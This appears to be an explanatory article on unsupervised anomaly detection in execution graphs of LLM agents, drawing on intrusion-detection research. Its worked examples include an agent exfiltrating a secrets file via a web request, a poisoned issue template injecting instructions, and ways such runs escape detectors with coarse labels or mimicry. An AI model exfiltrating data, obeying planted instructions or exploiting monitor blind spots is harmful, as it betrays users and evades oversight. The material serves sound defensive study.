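# Unsupervised anomaly detection in execution graphs of software agents

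## What is an execution graph, and what does it mean to score a run without labels?

Unsupervised anomaly detection is a family of statistical methods for finding unusual items in a collection when nobody has labeled any of them good or bad. Here the items are runs of software agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action. It takes a request, calls a tool such as a file editor or a web browser, receives the result, chooses again, and stops when it reports back. A *run* is one execution from request to end, and a *trace* is the log of that run, which records the steps, their order, and their inputs and outputs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such logs as semi-structured because the logging framework fixes the type of each step and its place in the hierarchy, while the contents, such as a user's question or a model's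 message, are mostly free text.

An *execution graph* represents a run as a network of nodes connected by arrows, called edges. The nodes are steps, and in some versions also agents, tools and files. An *execution edge* means that one step followed another, called it or handed control to it. A *dependency edge* means that a step used something an earlier step produced or read. Execution edges require no extra logging or inference, as Zhao pointed out in *GRADE* (2026), because a trace already records the order of its steps. No trace records what a step relied on, so dependency edges must be inferred from shared files visible in the trace, captured by extra logging, or assumed.

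A detector takes in the graph and returns an *anomaly score*, a number that is higher the less the run resembles the runs it is compared with, called the *reference set*. The reference set is the detector's only source for what counts as normal.

### Three runs of a coding agent

Three invented runs of an agent that fixes reported bugs illustrate what such a score can detect. In run N, the ordinary one, the agent reads the bug report, reads a file, edits the file, runs the tests and reports back. Run U also has five steps, but the agent reads a file of secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and sends a web request instead of editing the file and running the tests. Run L is the same as N, except that the agent edits the file and runs the tests six times because the tests failed after each of the first five edits.

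| Run | Steps | Execution edges |
|---|---|---|
| N | 5 | issue → file; file → edit; edit → tests; tests → report |
| U | 5 | issue → file; file → secrets; secrets → web request; web request → report |
| L | 15 | issue → file; file → edit; edit → tests (6 times); tests → edit (5 times); tests → report |

Suppose the reference set holds a thousand earlier runs of the same agent. Most look like N, but in a fair number the first edit failed the tests and the agent tried again once or twice. Every kind of edge in L therefore occurs in the reference set, including the step back from tests to edit, and L is unusual only in its number of edges. U has as many steps and edges as N, so a check on length would miss it, but three of its four edges join steps that no earlier run joined.

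An older security paper, *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (Han, Pasquier and Seltzer, 2018), describes a case similar to U. An insider installs a script that gathers the documents on a server and then has to send them out, for example to a foreign machine. Each step may be allowed on its own, but the theft becomes visible once a graph connects the gathering to the sending. Dependency edges are worth recording for such cases. The execution edges of U show only that the web request came after the agent read the secrets, while a dependency edge between the two would mean that the request used what the agent had read, which is much more alarming.

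The first of two simple scores is the share of a run's edges that never appear in the reference set. N and L get 0, and U gets 3/4. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for agents, uses a similar idea. It cuts execution paths into short units, checks whether each unit of a new run has appeared before, and then checks whether the conditions attached to that unit hold.

The other score counts how often each edge occurs and adds up the differences from N's counts. U lacks three of N's edges and has three that N lacks, for a total of 6. L has five extra edges from edit to tests and five from tests back to edit, for a total of 10. L, which was slow but did its job, therefore ranks highest by this score, while U ranks highest by the share of new edges. Both scores are defensible ways to measure how unlike the others a run is.

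### From a score to an alarm

A score flags nothing until somebody chooses a *threshold*, the value above which a run counts as suspicious. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SKYNET*, a detector for systems of several agents, set the problem out formally. Write G for the graph of a run, S(G) for its score and η for the threshold. The detector flags the run when S(G) > η. The aim is to choose S and η so as to

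minimise P(S(G) ≤ η) over anomalous runs, subject to P(S(G) > η) ≤ ε over benign runs.

The goal is to miss as few anomalous runs as possible while flagging no more than a share ε of the good ones. Without examples of anomalous runs, a developer can enforce only the limit on flagged good runs. Zhang and colleagues score the runs they trust and set the threshold η so that a share 1 − ε of them score at or below it. With 1,000 trusted runs and ε at 1%, about ten score above η. This doesn't guarantee that anomalous runs will also score above η.

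Several measures describe how well a detector flags bad runs. Suppose 20 of 200 runs are bad, and the detector flags 30 runs, 15 of which are bad. *Recall* is the share of bad runs that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are bad, here 15 of 30, or 50%. Precision drops as bad runs become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. The *false positive rate* is the share of good runs that the detector flags, here 15 of 180, or about 8%.

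*ROC-AUC* needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores above a randomly chosen good one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 bad runs tend to score lower than good ones. For the same runs and labels, the ROC-AUC can change with how difference is measured. If U is bad and N and L are good, scoring by share of new edges ranks U above both, so the ROC-AUC is 1. Scoring by edge counts ranks U (6) above N (0) but below L (10), so the ROC-AUC is 0.5.

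All four measures require labels. A detector can run on unlabelled data, but we can calculate its recall or ROC-AUC only if we know which runs were bad.

### Anomaly, failure, attack

An *anomaly* is a rare run. A *failure* is a run in which the agent did not do the task. An *attack* is a run that somebody deliberately steered. Each can occur without the other two, though writers on agents often conflate them.

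L is only an anomaly. Its six rounds of editing are unusual, but the agent fixed the bug and nobody interfered. Similar cases occur in the recorded activity of whole computers. Han and colleagues note that a burst of this activity often indicates an attack, but the harmless task of building an operating-system kernel also generates records at a high rate.

Zhao gives an example of a failed run that looks normal. A booking agent reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it, but the price goes stale in between. The run fails even though its steps ran in the same order as in any successful booking.

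A run can also be attacked without failing or being unusual. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the template that every bug report in a project uses, telling the agent to add one extra line to whatever file it edits. The agent reads, edits, tests and reports just as in N, and it fixes the bug. The extra line isn't rare either, because the same thing happens in every run.

U is an anomaly, and it is also a failure because the agent never made the edit. It is an attack if the agent opened the secrets file because of an instruction someone planted in the issue, but not if the model opened it by mistake, and the graph is identical in both cases.

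Treating rarity and failure as the same thing causes problems when someone builds a test. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which graph anomalies are rare or unusual patterns that deviate significantly from the majority. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which teams of agents solve escape-room puzzles, instead labels every failed action as an anomaly. In its evaluation set, 19.68% of the labelled actions are anomalous, which is too many to call rare. The mismatch is greater for whole rooms. Teams solved 48.0% of the rooms with the best of five backbones (the language models that drive the agents) and 17.1% with the worst. Under the worst backbone, success is the unusual outcome, so a detector that looks for rare runs would, if anything, be more likely to flag the successes.

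An evaluation also has to specify whether "failure" means a failed action or an unsolved puzzle. Ma and colleagues found that between 7.7% and 30.4% of failures, depending on the backbone, were silent, meaning that an action failed but the agents still solved the puzzle. Flagging such an action counts as a correct detection if failures are scored by action, but as a false alarm if they are scored by puzzle.

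Zhang and colleagues deliberately apply one decision rule to both attacks and the system's own failures, arguing that both make a run diverge from ordinary execution. Han and colleagues openly stated the security half of this assumption years earlier, writing that the approach presumes intrusions are highly correlated with abnormal behaviour. The assumption is reasonable for U, but it fails for the stale price and the poisoned template, at least when the graph contains only steps and their order.

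Wang and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal or expected behaviour, from failure diagnosis, which locates or explains a failure that someone has already observed. But of the nine anomaly detectors they compare, five target safety risks, two target execution failures and two target both. Rarity is therefore a proxy for some other property that people care about, and how well it works as a proxy varies by property and has to be tested.

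### Unsupervised or one-class?

In this literature, "unsupervised" refers to two kinds of detector. A developer fits a strictly *unsupervised* detector on unfiltered, unlabelled runs, including any anomalous ones. A *one-class* detector learns only from runs that somebody trusts to be normal. People often call it unsupervised because it needs no labelled anomalies, but trusting those runs to be normal amounts to labelling each of them.

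Suppose three runs like U have slipped into the coding agent's reference set of a thousand runs. The share of new edges in U falls from 3/4 to 0, because each of its edges has now occurred before, and the detector misses the run it was meant to find. A score based on frequency still works, because an edge from an ordinary file to the secrets file is very rare when it occurs in only three runs out of a thousand. So a test for novelty suits one-class data, while unscreened data call for a test of rarity. That test works only as long as the bad runs stay rare, and if a third of the runs looked like U, neither test would help.

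The meaning of the threshold η also depends on whether the runs used to set it were screened. If those runs are all good, setting η at the 99th percentile of their scores keeps the false positive rate near 1%. With unscreened runs, the same percentile only fixes the total share of runs flagged at about 1%, and an unknown part of that 1% consists of bad runs.

Papers sometimes classify the same method differently. The well-known method DOMINANT is a graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph, tries to rebuild it, and gives a high score to whatever it rebuilds badly. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* presents DOMINANT as a pioneer of unsupervised detection, while Ma and colleagues, who treat unsupervised and one-class as separate settings, classify it as one-class. Both can be correct, because the terms describe the training data, and a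 developer can fit the same algorithm on screened or unscreened graphs. In Ma and colleagues' results, DOMINANT reached a ROC-AUC of 0.70, whereas the only unsupervised methods with a meaningful signal reached 0.54 to 0.60. A reader who mistook the 0.70 for an unsupervised result would expect too much from unscreened traces.

*AgentTether* (2026), a system for diagnosing and repairing agent runs, pairs a learned model of normal execution with a second detector that needs no training and scores steps within a single run. Neither uses failure labels, but that description also fits both unsupervised and one-class detectors. Readers can tell them apart by checking where the reference runs came from and who judged them to be normal. Zhang and colleagues state that their detector trains only on benign runs, and they assume that a representative collection of such runs is available.

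### Why so few runs have labels

Labelled examples of attacks and data thefts are scarce because such runs are rare, which is the usual explanation for missing labels. A team may well collect thousands of traces without seeing one. Plain failures are plentiful in *MAADBench*, but they are hard to label in real use because few real requests come with a known answer. Ma and colleagues could label every action automatically because they built each puzzle from parts with known answers.

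Labels also become outdated. Zhang and colleagues argue that anomaly labels differ between deployments and cover only the threats in the catalogue used to produce them, so a new kind of attack has no label. Changing an agent's backbone model can also produce failures that existing labels don't cover. In tests by Ma and colleagues, agents on DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half of the steps that asked them to observe a clue, while agents on each of the other four backbones failed fewer than 3% of them. Labelled failures from those four would have been poor training data for detecting DeepSeek-R1's failures.

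Even a patient expert with a complete record would have trouble labelling execution graphs. Han and colleagues warn against marking the whole graph of a compromised machine as an intrusion, since parts of it are benign. The graph of a seemingly normal execution may also contain unexpected errors that deviate from normal behaviour but have nothing to do with an attack.

There are also too many runs for people to read. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, September 2026) reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an offline monitor at the company flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

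## How is the record of a run turned into a graph?

The edges listed for runs N, U and L depend on decisions that have not been explained yet. Before a detector can compare two runs, a developer has to decide what counts as a step, what to call each step and which steps to join. Different decisions give the same three runs different scores.

### From log lines to steps

A raw trace is usually a file of JSON, YAML or plain text. Its layout depends on the framework, the software that gives an agent its tools and workflow. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, needed 45 parsers to read coding runs from 43 frameworks because no common format exists. Their parsers turn each log into a series of records, each holding the model's reasoning (where the framework exposes it), the action and the response that came back. Without the reasoning, run N might look like this:

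| Step | Action | Target | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read issue | issue 214 | "parse.py crashes on empty input" |
| 2 | read file | parse.py | the file's contents |
| 3 | edit file | parse.py | saved |
| 4 | run tests | whole project | all passed |
| 5 | report | user | none |

Building the graph requires choosing what counts as one step. Many frameworks log one record per call to the language model, while others log one per stage of a fixed pipeline, so step counts from the two aren't comparable. An agent may also pack several shell commands into a single call. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) split such calls into separate actions in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. They leave the model's reasoning out of the graph because every action follows from some reasoning and one piece of reasoning is hard to distinguish from another.

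The simplest graph has one node per step, so N has five nodes. Its execution edges follow the order of the log, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5.

The developer can then attach *attributes*, which are details stored on a node or edge that don't change the shape of the graph, such as the text of an edit or the result of a test. *CockpitHAT* (2026), a method for tracing faults in teams of agents that run a car's cockpit, stores the state of the vehicle as attributes. The poisoned bug-report template described earlier would show up only in the text of the edit, so a detector that uses only the connections between steps would miss it.

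### Dependency edges and the evidence for them

When the agent edited parse.py in step 3, it had both the bug report and the file's contents available. The trace doesn't record which of them it used. Zhao therefore puts dependency edges in a separate layer and grades each one by the evidence for it. In this scheme, called GRADE, a run is

G = (V, E_X, E_D, τ, t, σ).

V is the set of nodes. The function τ gives each node a type (agent, decision, tool or resource), and t gives its time. A resource is something a step can read or write, such as a file or a database row. E_X is the set of execution edges, which record that an agent emitted a step or that control passed from one step to the next. E_D is the set of dependency edges, each of which runs from an earlier node u to a later node v, so t(u) < t(v).

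The last function, σ, grades each dependency edge. An edge is *observed* if the trace shows the access, as when two steps name the same file. It is *declared* if somebody added logging to capture reads and writes that the raw trace omits. Otherwise it is *inferred* under a stated assumption. The weakest assumption, full history, is that every step used every earlier step.

Even when we know that a step read a file, we still have to decide which earlier step its edge should start from. Zhao calls this the edge's attachment and uses different rules for different data. In coding and web runs, an access attaches to the most recent earlier access to the same resource. On tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents work with a database, each write that matters attaches to every prior read. This gives an upper bound on the write's dependencies, because the trace doesn't show which read the write used.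 On a related benchmark, tau2-bench, when a step uses an identifier, the edge starts from the most recent earlier step that produced it.

Each rule gives run N a different graph. The table covers the case where only the bug report mentions the name parse.py and the edit is the only write.

| Rule | Dependency edges in N |
|---|---|
| Most recent access to the same resource | 2 → 3 |
| Every prior read, for each write | 1 → 3, 2 → 3 |
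| Most recent step that produced the identifier | 1 → 2, 1 → 3 |
| Same resource, with added logging of the files that the tests open | 2 → 3, 3 → 4 |
| Full history | all 10 pairs |

The tests in step 4 ran the edited code, but the raw trace shows only the command to run them, so the edge 3 → 4 needs extra logging. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes logging of this kind, which records the arguments of every tool call as "used" and its results as "generated". These records still don't show where an argument came from, so someone has to match it to an earlier result to draw an edge.

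Run U is harder because the important edge goes from the secrets file to the web request. The same-resource rule misses this edge because the request doesn't include the file's name. The identifier rule could add it if a password appears word for word in the request, but not if the agent encoded the password first. If the request counts as a write, linking it to every prior read adds the edge, along with edges from the bug report and the source file. This rule would also add such an edge in a harmless run where the agent read a key for one purpose and later sent an unrelated request.

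Even an observed edge is weak evidence that one step relied on another, because, as Zhao warns, it records only that they accessed the same resource. An agent can open a file, learn nothing from it, and edit it using only the bug report. No collection of agent runs has large-scale labels for what each step relied on, so nobody can yet measure how often the rules are wrong. Even a correct edge wouldn't show whether the information justified the step. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influenced a step from information that supports it, since a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

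The rule also affects how far back the edges reach. The typical dependency edge spans 14.5 steps in tau-bench runs, compared with two to four in the other five sets of runs that Zhao examined. Much of this difference probably comes from attaching each write to every prior read. Some methods, such as *CockpitHAT*, save time by looking back only a limited distance, and a limit of nine steps would remove 76% of the tau-bench edges. Some runs, including 18% of those from tau-bench, have no dependency edges, so a detector that used only this layer would have no data for them.

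Full history avoids missing edges by drawing one between every pair of steps. A run of n steps then has n(n − 1)/2 dependency edges, which is 10 for N and 105 for L. The count depends only on the length of the run, so a graph full of these inferred edges can look like detailed evidence when it contains none. Keeping the grade on each edge at least lets a reader see that the edges are inferred. Zhao has tested only layers in which every edge has the same grade, so it is unknown whether a detector could make good use of mixed grades.

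### Agents, steps or extracted facts

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses agents and tools as nodes, instead of steps, and draws messages and tool calls as edges with timestamps. It builds a static graph of every interaction the design allows, taken from the system's configuration, and a second graph of the interactions that took place. Comparing the two can reveal an agent using a tool it was never meant to have.

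This works well for showing who talked to whom, but it leaves out much of what a single agent does. N becomes one agent joined to a file reader, an editor and a test runner, and L has the same nodes with more calls between them. Agent graphs can also hide an attack. In an email assistant studied by He and colleagues, an ordinary automatic reply passes from the email listener to the classifier, the responder and the sender. A malicious email that tricks the responder into sending false information takes the same path. The two cases differ in the content of the messages, which their system inspects with a language model.

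In a third approach, a language model reads the trace and extracts a *knowledge graph*, a network of things and named relations between them. *AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues) allows six types of node: agent, task, tool, input, output and human. For N, the graph might show that the agent consumed the bug report, performed the task of fixing the bug, and produced a patch for the user. The program cuts long traces into overlapping windows, extracts a small graph from each, and merges the results. It then checks that all nodes and relations have permitted types.

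A graph that a model extracts from the trace can include relations that no rule about files would find, but the model may also invent relations or leave them out. Wu and colleagues reduce the risk of invented relations by linking every node and edge to the lines of the trace that support it, so that a person can check them. These links can't reveal omissions, because a missing relation has no link. If the model extracts slightly different graphs from two nearly identical runs, an anomaly detector will measure inconsistency in the extraction as well as differences in the agents' behaviour.

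Many of these graphs are simplified versions of the two-layer graph. Zhao compares six published views of agent runs with it and derives the simpler ones by deleting types of node, deleting or merging a layer of edges, contracting an agent's steps into one node, or dropping the grades. Data-lineage graphs, which record what produced each piece of data, leave out the execution layer, so two consecutive steps that exchanged nothing have no edge between them. GPTSwarm, a system that represents teams of agents as graphs, uses the same edges for order and information flow, so a step that ignored its input looks the same as one that used it.

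### Merging repeated steps

With one node per step, L is a chain of 15 nodes, three times as long as N. If all edits to parse.py share one node and all test runs share another, L has the same five nodes and the same edges as N, plus an edge from the tests back to the edit, which makes a loop. A detector that ignores how often each edge was used could distinguish L from N only by that extra edge.

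How far L shrinks depends on when two steps count as the same. Liu and colleagues merge two actions only if their types and arguments match. The six edits in L presumably contained different code, so they would stay separate, while the identical test commands would merge. *DeLoop* (2026), a study of agents that get stuck, counts a step as a repeat only if it also gets the same response as before. In one of its examples, an agent searches three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it found, and gets the same coordinates each time. Under this rule, L would contain no repeats if every test run gave a different result.

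| Steps share a node if they have the same | Nodes in N | Nodes in L |
|---|---|---|
| action and target | 5 | 5 |
| action and full arguments | 5 | 10 |
| action, full arguments and response | 5 | 15 |

In practice, matching on full arguments merges fairly little. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, applied the method of Liu and colleagues to 3,973 coding runs and found that it shrank the graphs by 9.60% to 28.22% on average, depending on the agent and its backbone. The merged graphs averaged about 35 nodes and 50 edges. Merged graphs show whether a run repeated any actions. Liu and colleagues describe two runs, with different backbones, that both fixed the same bug in Django, a web framework. One had 13 distinct actions and 14 transitions, which means that two of its 15 actions were repeats. The other had nine distinct actions and eight transitions, which formed a chain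 with no loops.

Merging steps can hide their purpose. An agent may run the tests before an edit to find a bug and again afterwards to check the fix, yet both steps may end up in the same node. Merging can also hide the order of steps. Suppose one agent reads, edits, reads, tests and reads, while another reads, tests, reads, edits and reads. Merged by action, the two runs have the same nodes and edge counts, but only the first agent tested its edit. Liu and colleagues keep the step number on each edge, which preserves the order for any detector that uses it.

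The same question arises across the runs in a reference set. One option is a prefix tree, in which runs share a path until they first differ. Runs that retried an edit once, twice and three times then each need a separate branch. *Behavior Graphs* (2026), a study of robots, instead merges all runs into one graph with a node for each kind of behaviour, so new orderings don't add nodes as they do in a prefix tree. Merging risks combining steps that only look equivalent. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) relies mainly on domain experts to decide which tool calls are interchangeable, such as whether two reads can happen in either order, because this depends on each tool's side effects and is hard to automate.

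### How detailed should the labels be?

A node's label determines which steps a detector treats as the same kind. The share of new edges, the first of the two scores introduced earlier, depends heavily on these labels. Suppose every bug report has a new number, every edit and final report has new text, and the agent reads the issue, the source file and the secrets with the same tool.

| Node label | Score of N | Score of L | Score of U |
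|---|---|---|---|
| Full call, with all arguments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Role of the step (issue, file, secrets, edit and so on) | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Name of the tool | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "Tool call" or "report" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The finest labels make every run unique, so all three get the maximum score, while the coarsest make U identical to N. Tool names fall in between, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a detector whose graph uses only tool names. With those labels, opening the secrets looks like any other file read, so U stands out only because of the web request. If the agent had sent the secrets with a tool it normally used after reading a file, U might not stand out at all.

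To choose the labels that separate U best, somebody has to know in advance that a secrets file differs from a source file. Even an unsupervised detector, for which nobody labelled any runs, can therefore depend on human judgement about what matters.

Ma, Li and colleagues sort 184 patterns of action into six coarse categories, such as exploration, modification and test. Any file read, for example, counts as exploration. Each step's label combines its category with whether the previous step produced an error and whether the step came early, midway or late in the run, which gives at most 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 labels. A node in their graph is a pair of consecutive labels. This would allow 1,296 nodes, but a typical run contains only a few dozen.

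The sorting agreed well with human judgement on 500 hand-labelled steps, but in one agent's runs 65% of the actions matched no known pattern and were labelled "unknown". The added context can also give the same step different labels in different runs. The agents in N and L did exactly the same things up to their first running of the tests, which was step 4 in both runs. Because "early" and "late" refer to thirds of the run, that step counts as late in N, which has 5 steps, and as early in L, which has 15.

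## What has intrusion detection learned from system calls and provenance graphs?

Security researchers had to decide how to label steps, and which steps to compare, long before language-model agents existed. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) studied *system calls*, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file, read it or start another program. They labelled each call by its name and discarded its arguments, so opening a password file and opening a letter had the same label. Even these coarse labels distinguished several attacks from normal use.

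### Short windows of system calls

Two runs of a large program rarely make exactly the same sequence of system calls, but short sequences recur because the program's code makes its calls at fixed places. The method therefore slides a short window along normal runs, stores the sequences that appear in it, and measures how much of a new run is missing from the store.

Suppose a normal run makes the calls open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap, where mmap makes a file available in memory. Windows of three calls give four different entries: open–read–mmap (which occurs twice), read–mmap–mmap, mmap–mmap–open and mmap–open–read. A new run makes the calls open, read, mmap, open, open, read.

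| Window in the new run | In the store? |
|---|---|
| open, read, mmap | yes |
| read, mmap, open | no |
| mmap, open, open | no |
| open, open, read | no |

Three of the four windows are unseen, for a score of 75%.

This comparison of whole windows comes from the group's later work, including Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*. In the 1996 method, Forrest and colleagues used pairs, recording which calls followed each call one place later, two places later and so on up to the end of the window. In the example, the new run contains nine such pairs, and three of them never occurred in the normal run: open directly followed by open, read followed by open two places later, and open followed by read two places later. The score is now 3/9, or 33%, for the same two runs and window length. A single odd call can cause a mismatch in every window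 that contains it, even when many of the pairs in those windows also occurred in the normal run.

A window of two is an execution edge between consecutive steps, so measuring the share of new edges is the same method with the shortest possible window. Longer windows can detect patterns that edges miss. For example, the runs in the coding agent's reference set contain at most three edits, while run L contains six. L has no new windows up to length five, but three of its ten windows of length six are new. However, longer windows also make more harmless runs look new.

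Forrest and colleagues tested their method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages, designed to cover as many normal variations as possible, and recorded over 1.5 million calls. With windows of six, about 1,500 pairs described all of this activity, and almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls or so. In other common programs, roughly 5% to 32% of the pairs were missing from sendmail's store.

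They then recorded attacks, failed attacks and one plain error. The results for windows of 11 were as follows.

| What happened | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|
| Attack that appends text to a protected file | 5.2% |
| Attack through the system log (four runs) | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Attack on the printing program | 2.2% |
| Two attempted break-ins that failed | 0.6% and 2.7% |
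| Mail accounts that forward to each other in a loop | 2.3% |

The forwarding loop in the last row was not an attack, but it scored higher than two of the four attacks. It was an anomaly and a failure, and any threshold on this score that flags all four attacks would also flag the loop.

These results also don't give a false positive rate. Forrest and colleagues added every mismatch they found in normal test messages to the store until none remained, so they were bound to report zero mismatches for normal sendmail. They acknowledged that any legitimate variation missing from the store would cause false alarms, and wanted to repeat the test on a busy mail server. The 1998 follow-up collected normal behaviour from both a live environment and artificial tests.

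Forrest and colleagues also expected their method to miss some attacks altogether. Privileged programs may make only ordinary calls when an intruder logs in with a stolen password or takes a file just before a program restricts access to it.

### Why the field moved to graphs

A list of system call names doesn't show which file a program opened or what happened to the contents afterwards. An intrusion can also spread over several programs and days. *THREATRACE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-day attack in which the attacker entered through a web browser, planted a file that then ran as a program and contacted the attacker's machine, planted a second program, and finally scanned another computer. Each program's calls might look ordinary on their own, but a provenance graph connects the programs through the files and processes they share.

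*PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) defines a provenance graph as one whose nodes are processes, files and network sockets, and whose edges are events such as a process reading a file. Each edge usually has a type (read, write, execute) and a time. Nodes have details such as a file path or the command that started a process. Han and colleagues argued in 2018 that these graphs give a view of the whole system that doesn't depend on how the attacker got in. They also warned that few existing methods could handle graphs that grow continuously and have so many details attached.

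As in agent graphs, the record doesn't show which of the files a process read influenced what it wrote. Long-running processes therefore accumulate dense, noisy histories. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) call this problem dependence explosion in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*.

Most of the research relies on recordings from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which attackers broke into monitored computers. *Accelerating Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Research with PIDSMaker* (Bilot, 2026) lists 13 of these data sets, one per computer and exercise. Together they take up about 1.5 terabytes but contain only 24 attacks.

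The main detectors built on these graphs learn from benign activity, so they are one-class in the sense used here. They differ in whether they learn to recognise a whole graph, a node or a single event.

### Summarising a whole graph

StreamSpot and Unicorn give each graph a single score. StreamSpot describes small local pieces of each graph, clusters the descriptions of benign graphs, and treats a new graph as abnormal if it fits no cluster. Unicorn uses *neighbourhood relabelling* (the Weisfeiler–Lehman method) to capture more of each node's context.

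Start by labelling each node with its type or name. In each round, every node v gets a new label that combines its own label with those of the nodes that point to it:

new label of v = (old label of v, old labels of all u with an edge u → v).

After one round, a label describes a node and its immediate predecessors. After two rounds, it also covers their predecessors, and so on. Counting how often each label occurs turns the graph into a list of counts that a program can compare with the lists from benign graphs.

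One round on runs N and U gives the following labels, with the preceding step in brackets.

| Step | N before | N after | U before | U after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | issue | issue (none) | issue | issue (none) |
| 2 | file | file (issue) | file | file (issue) |
| 3 | edit | edit (file) | secrets | secrets (file) |
| 4 | tests | tests (edit) | web request | web request (secrets) |
| 5 | report | report (tests) | report | report (web request) |

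Before relabelling, the two runs share the three labels issue, file and report. Afterwards they share only two, because a report that follows a test run now gets a different label from one that follows a web request. The differences in label counts add up to 4 before the round and 6 after it. If the labels also included the steps that come next, two rounds of relabelling would leave N and U with no labels in common.

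On a computer that runs for weeks, the summary has to be kept up to date without storing everything.

Unicorn maintains a compact sketch of the label counts as events arrive and learns how a benign machine's sketch changes over time. Wang and colleagues attribute Unicorn's improvement over StreamSpot to its wider context and evolving model.

They also explain why whole-graph summaries can miss an intrusion. In their two-day example, the attack made up fewer than 30,000 nodes among millions of benign ones. That is less than 1% of the graph, so the graph's summary still looks much like the summary of an uncompromised machine. U stands out after one round because it has only five steps. The same three odd steps would barely change the counts in a run of several thousand. A score for the whole graph also doesn't show an analyst where to look.

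### Predicting what a node is

threaTrace scores nodes instead. It hides a node's type and tries to predict it from the node's surroundings, using GraphSAGE, a neural network that combines information from a node's neighbours. Training uses only benign activity, so the network learns how each type of node normally behaves. If it then predicts the wrong type for a node, threaTrace treats that node as abnormal.

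This turns a problem without labelled attacks into an ordinary classification task, because the graph already records every node's type. Some types are much more common than others, so Wang and colleagues train several models to cover the different kinds of benign node. Their system waits a set time and allows a certain number of abnormal nodes before raising an alarm.

In Wang and colleagues' example, one of the planted programs had thousands of connections to remote addresses, quite unlike a normal desktop program on the same machine. Both programs are process nodes in the graph, but only the desktop program has the local structure of a typical process. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume such a difference, because their method depends on an attacker's node having a different local structure from benign nodes of the same type.

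Suppose we hide the label of the third step in run U. A model trained on runs like N has learned that an edit follows a source file, so it would probably predict "edit". The actual label is "secrets", so the detector flags the step. If both kinds of step were labeled "tool call", the prediction would be correct and the detector would miss the step.

Wang and colleagues report that threaTrace outperformed three earlier detectors on three public data sets, and that it could locate the abnormal nodes as well as raise an alarm.

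### Predicting the type of each event

Kairos scores individual edges. When an event connects two nodes, a neural network predicts the event's type from the nodes' details, their neighbours and their recent history. A standard measure of the network's error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the actual type, so events with a low predicted probability have high errors. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.90 to a process reading a certain file, 0.08 to writing to it and 0.02 to executing it. With natural logarithms, a read has an error of 0.11 and an execution has an error of 3.9.

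Kairos can therefore flag a familiar process that does something unusual to a familiar file. But it predicts the type of event between two nodes, given that an event happened. In a plain chain of agent steps, every execution edge has the same type, "came next", so a model would predict that type perfectly and flag nothing in U. To use this approach for agents, a developer would need several edge types or would have to predict the next step instead.

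All of these detectors tend to give lower scores to behaviour deliberately made to resemble normal activity, so a low score doesn't prove that a run was harmless.

### The 2025 comparison

By 2025, papers on provenance detectors were reporting near-perfect results. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Sometimes Simpler is Better* by implementing eight detectors in a single framework. The team's *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) lists them as threaTrace, Kairos, SIGL, MAGIC, NodLink, Flash, R-CAID and Orthrus. The comparison left out StreamSpot and Unicorn, so it does not directly test whole-graph summaries.

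The simple baseline was Velox, a small neural network described in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025). For each event, Velox uses word2vec to convert the text attached to the two nodes, such as file paths, commands and network addresses, into numbers. Word2vec gives similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. Velox then predicts the event's type from these numbers, and the prediction error is the anomaly score. This is the same task as in Kairos, but Velox doesn't use the nodes' other neighbours or their history, so it hardly uses the graph.

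Velox matched or beat the best existing *attack detection precision* (ADP) on five of seven DARPA data sets, while running faster and using less memory. Lowering a detector's threshold helps it find more attacks, but it usually flags more harmless nodes too. ADP summarises this trade-off, and equals 1 if the detector can find every attack without flagging any harmless nodes. An attack counts as found if the detector flags at least one of its nodes.

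On a recording called Cadets, which contains three attacks, only Velox and Orthrus scored close to 1. Bilot and Pasquier write that they hadn't expected text alone to work so well. This result suggests that much of what the larger models detected on these recordings was unfamiliar names, which can be detected without a graph. The evidence is limited, because the same research group made Velox, Orthrus, the framework and the labels, and the data sets contain few attacks.

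### Flaws in labels, tuning and data

Bilot and Pasquier found that earlier papers counted far too many nodes as malicious. One common scheme labeled every node within two steps of a known attack node as malicious. Suppose an attacker's program opens a system file that 5,000 ordinary programs also use. The file is one step from the attacker's program and the ordinary programs are two steps away, so the scheme labels them all malicious. A detector that flags those programs is then credited with 5,000 correct detections.

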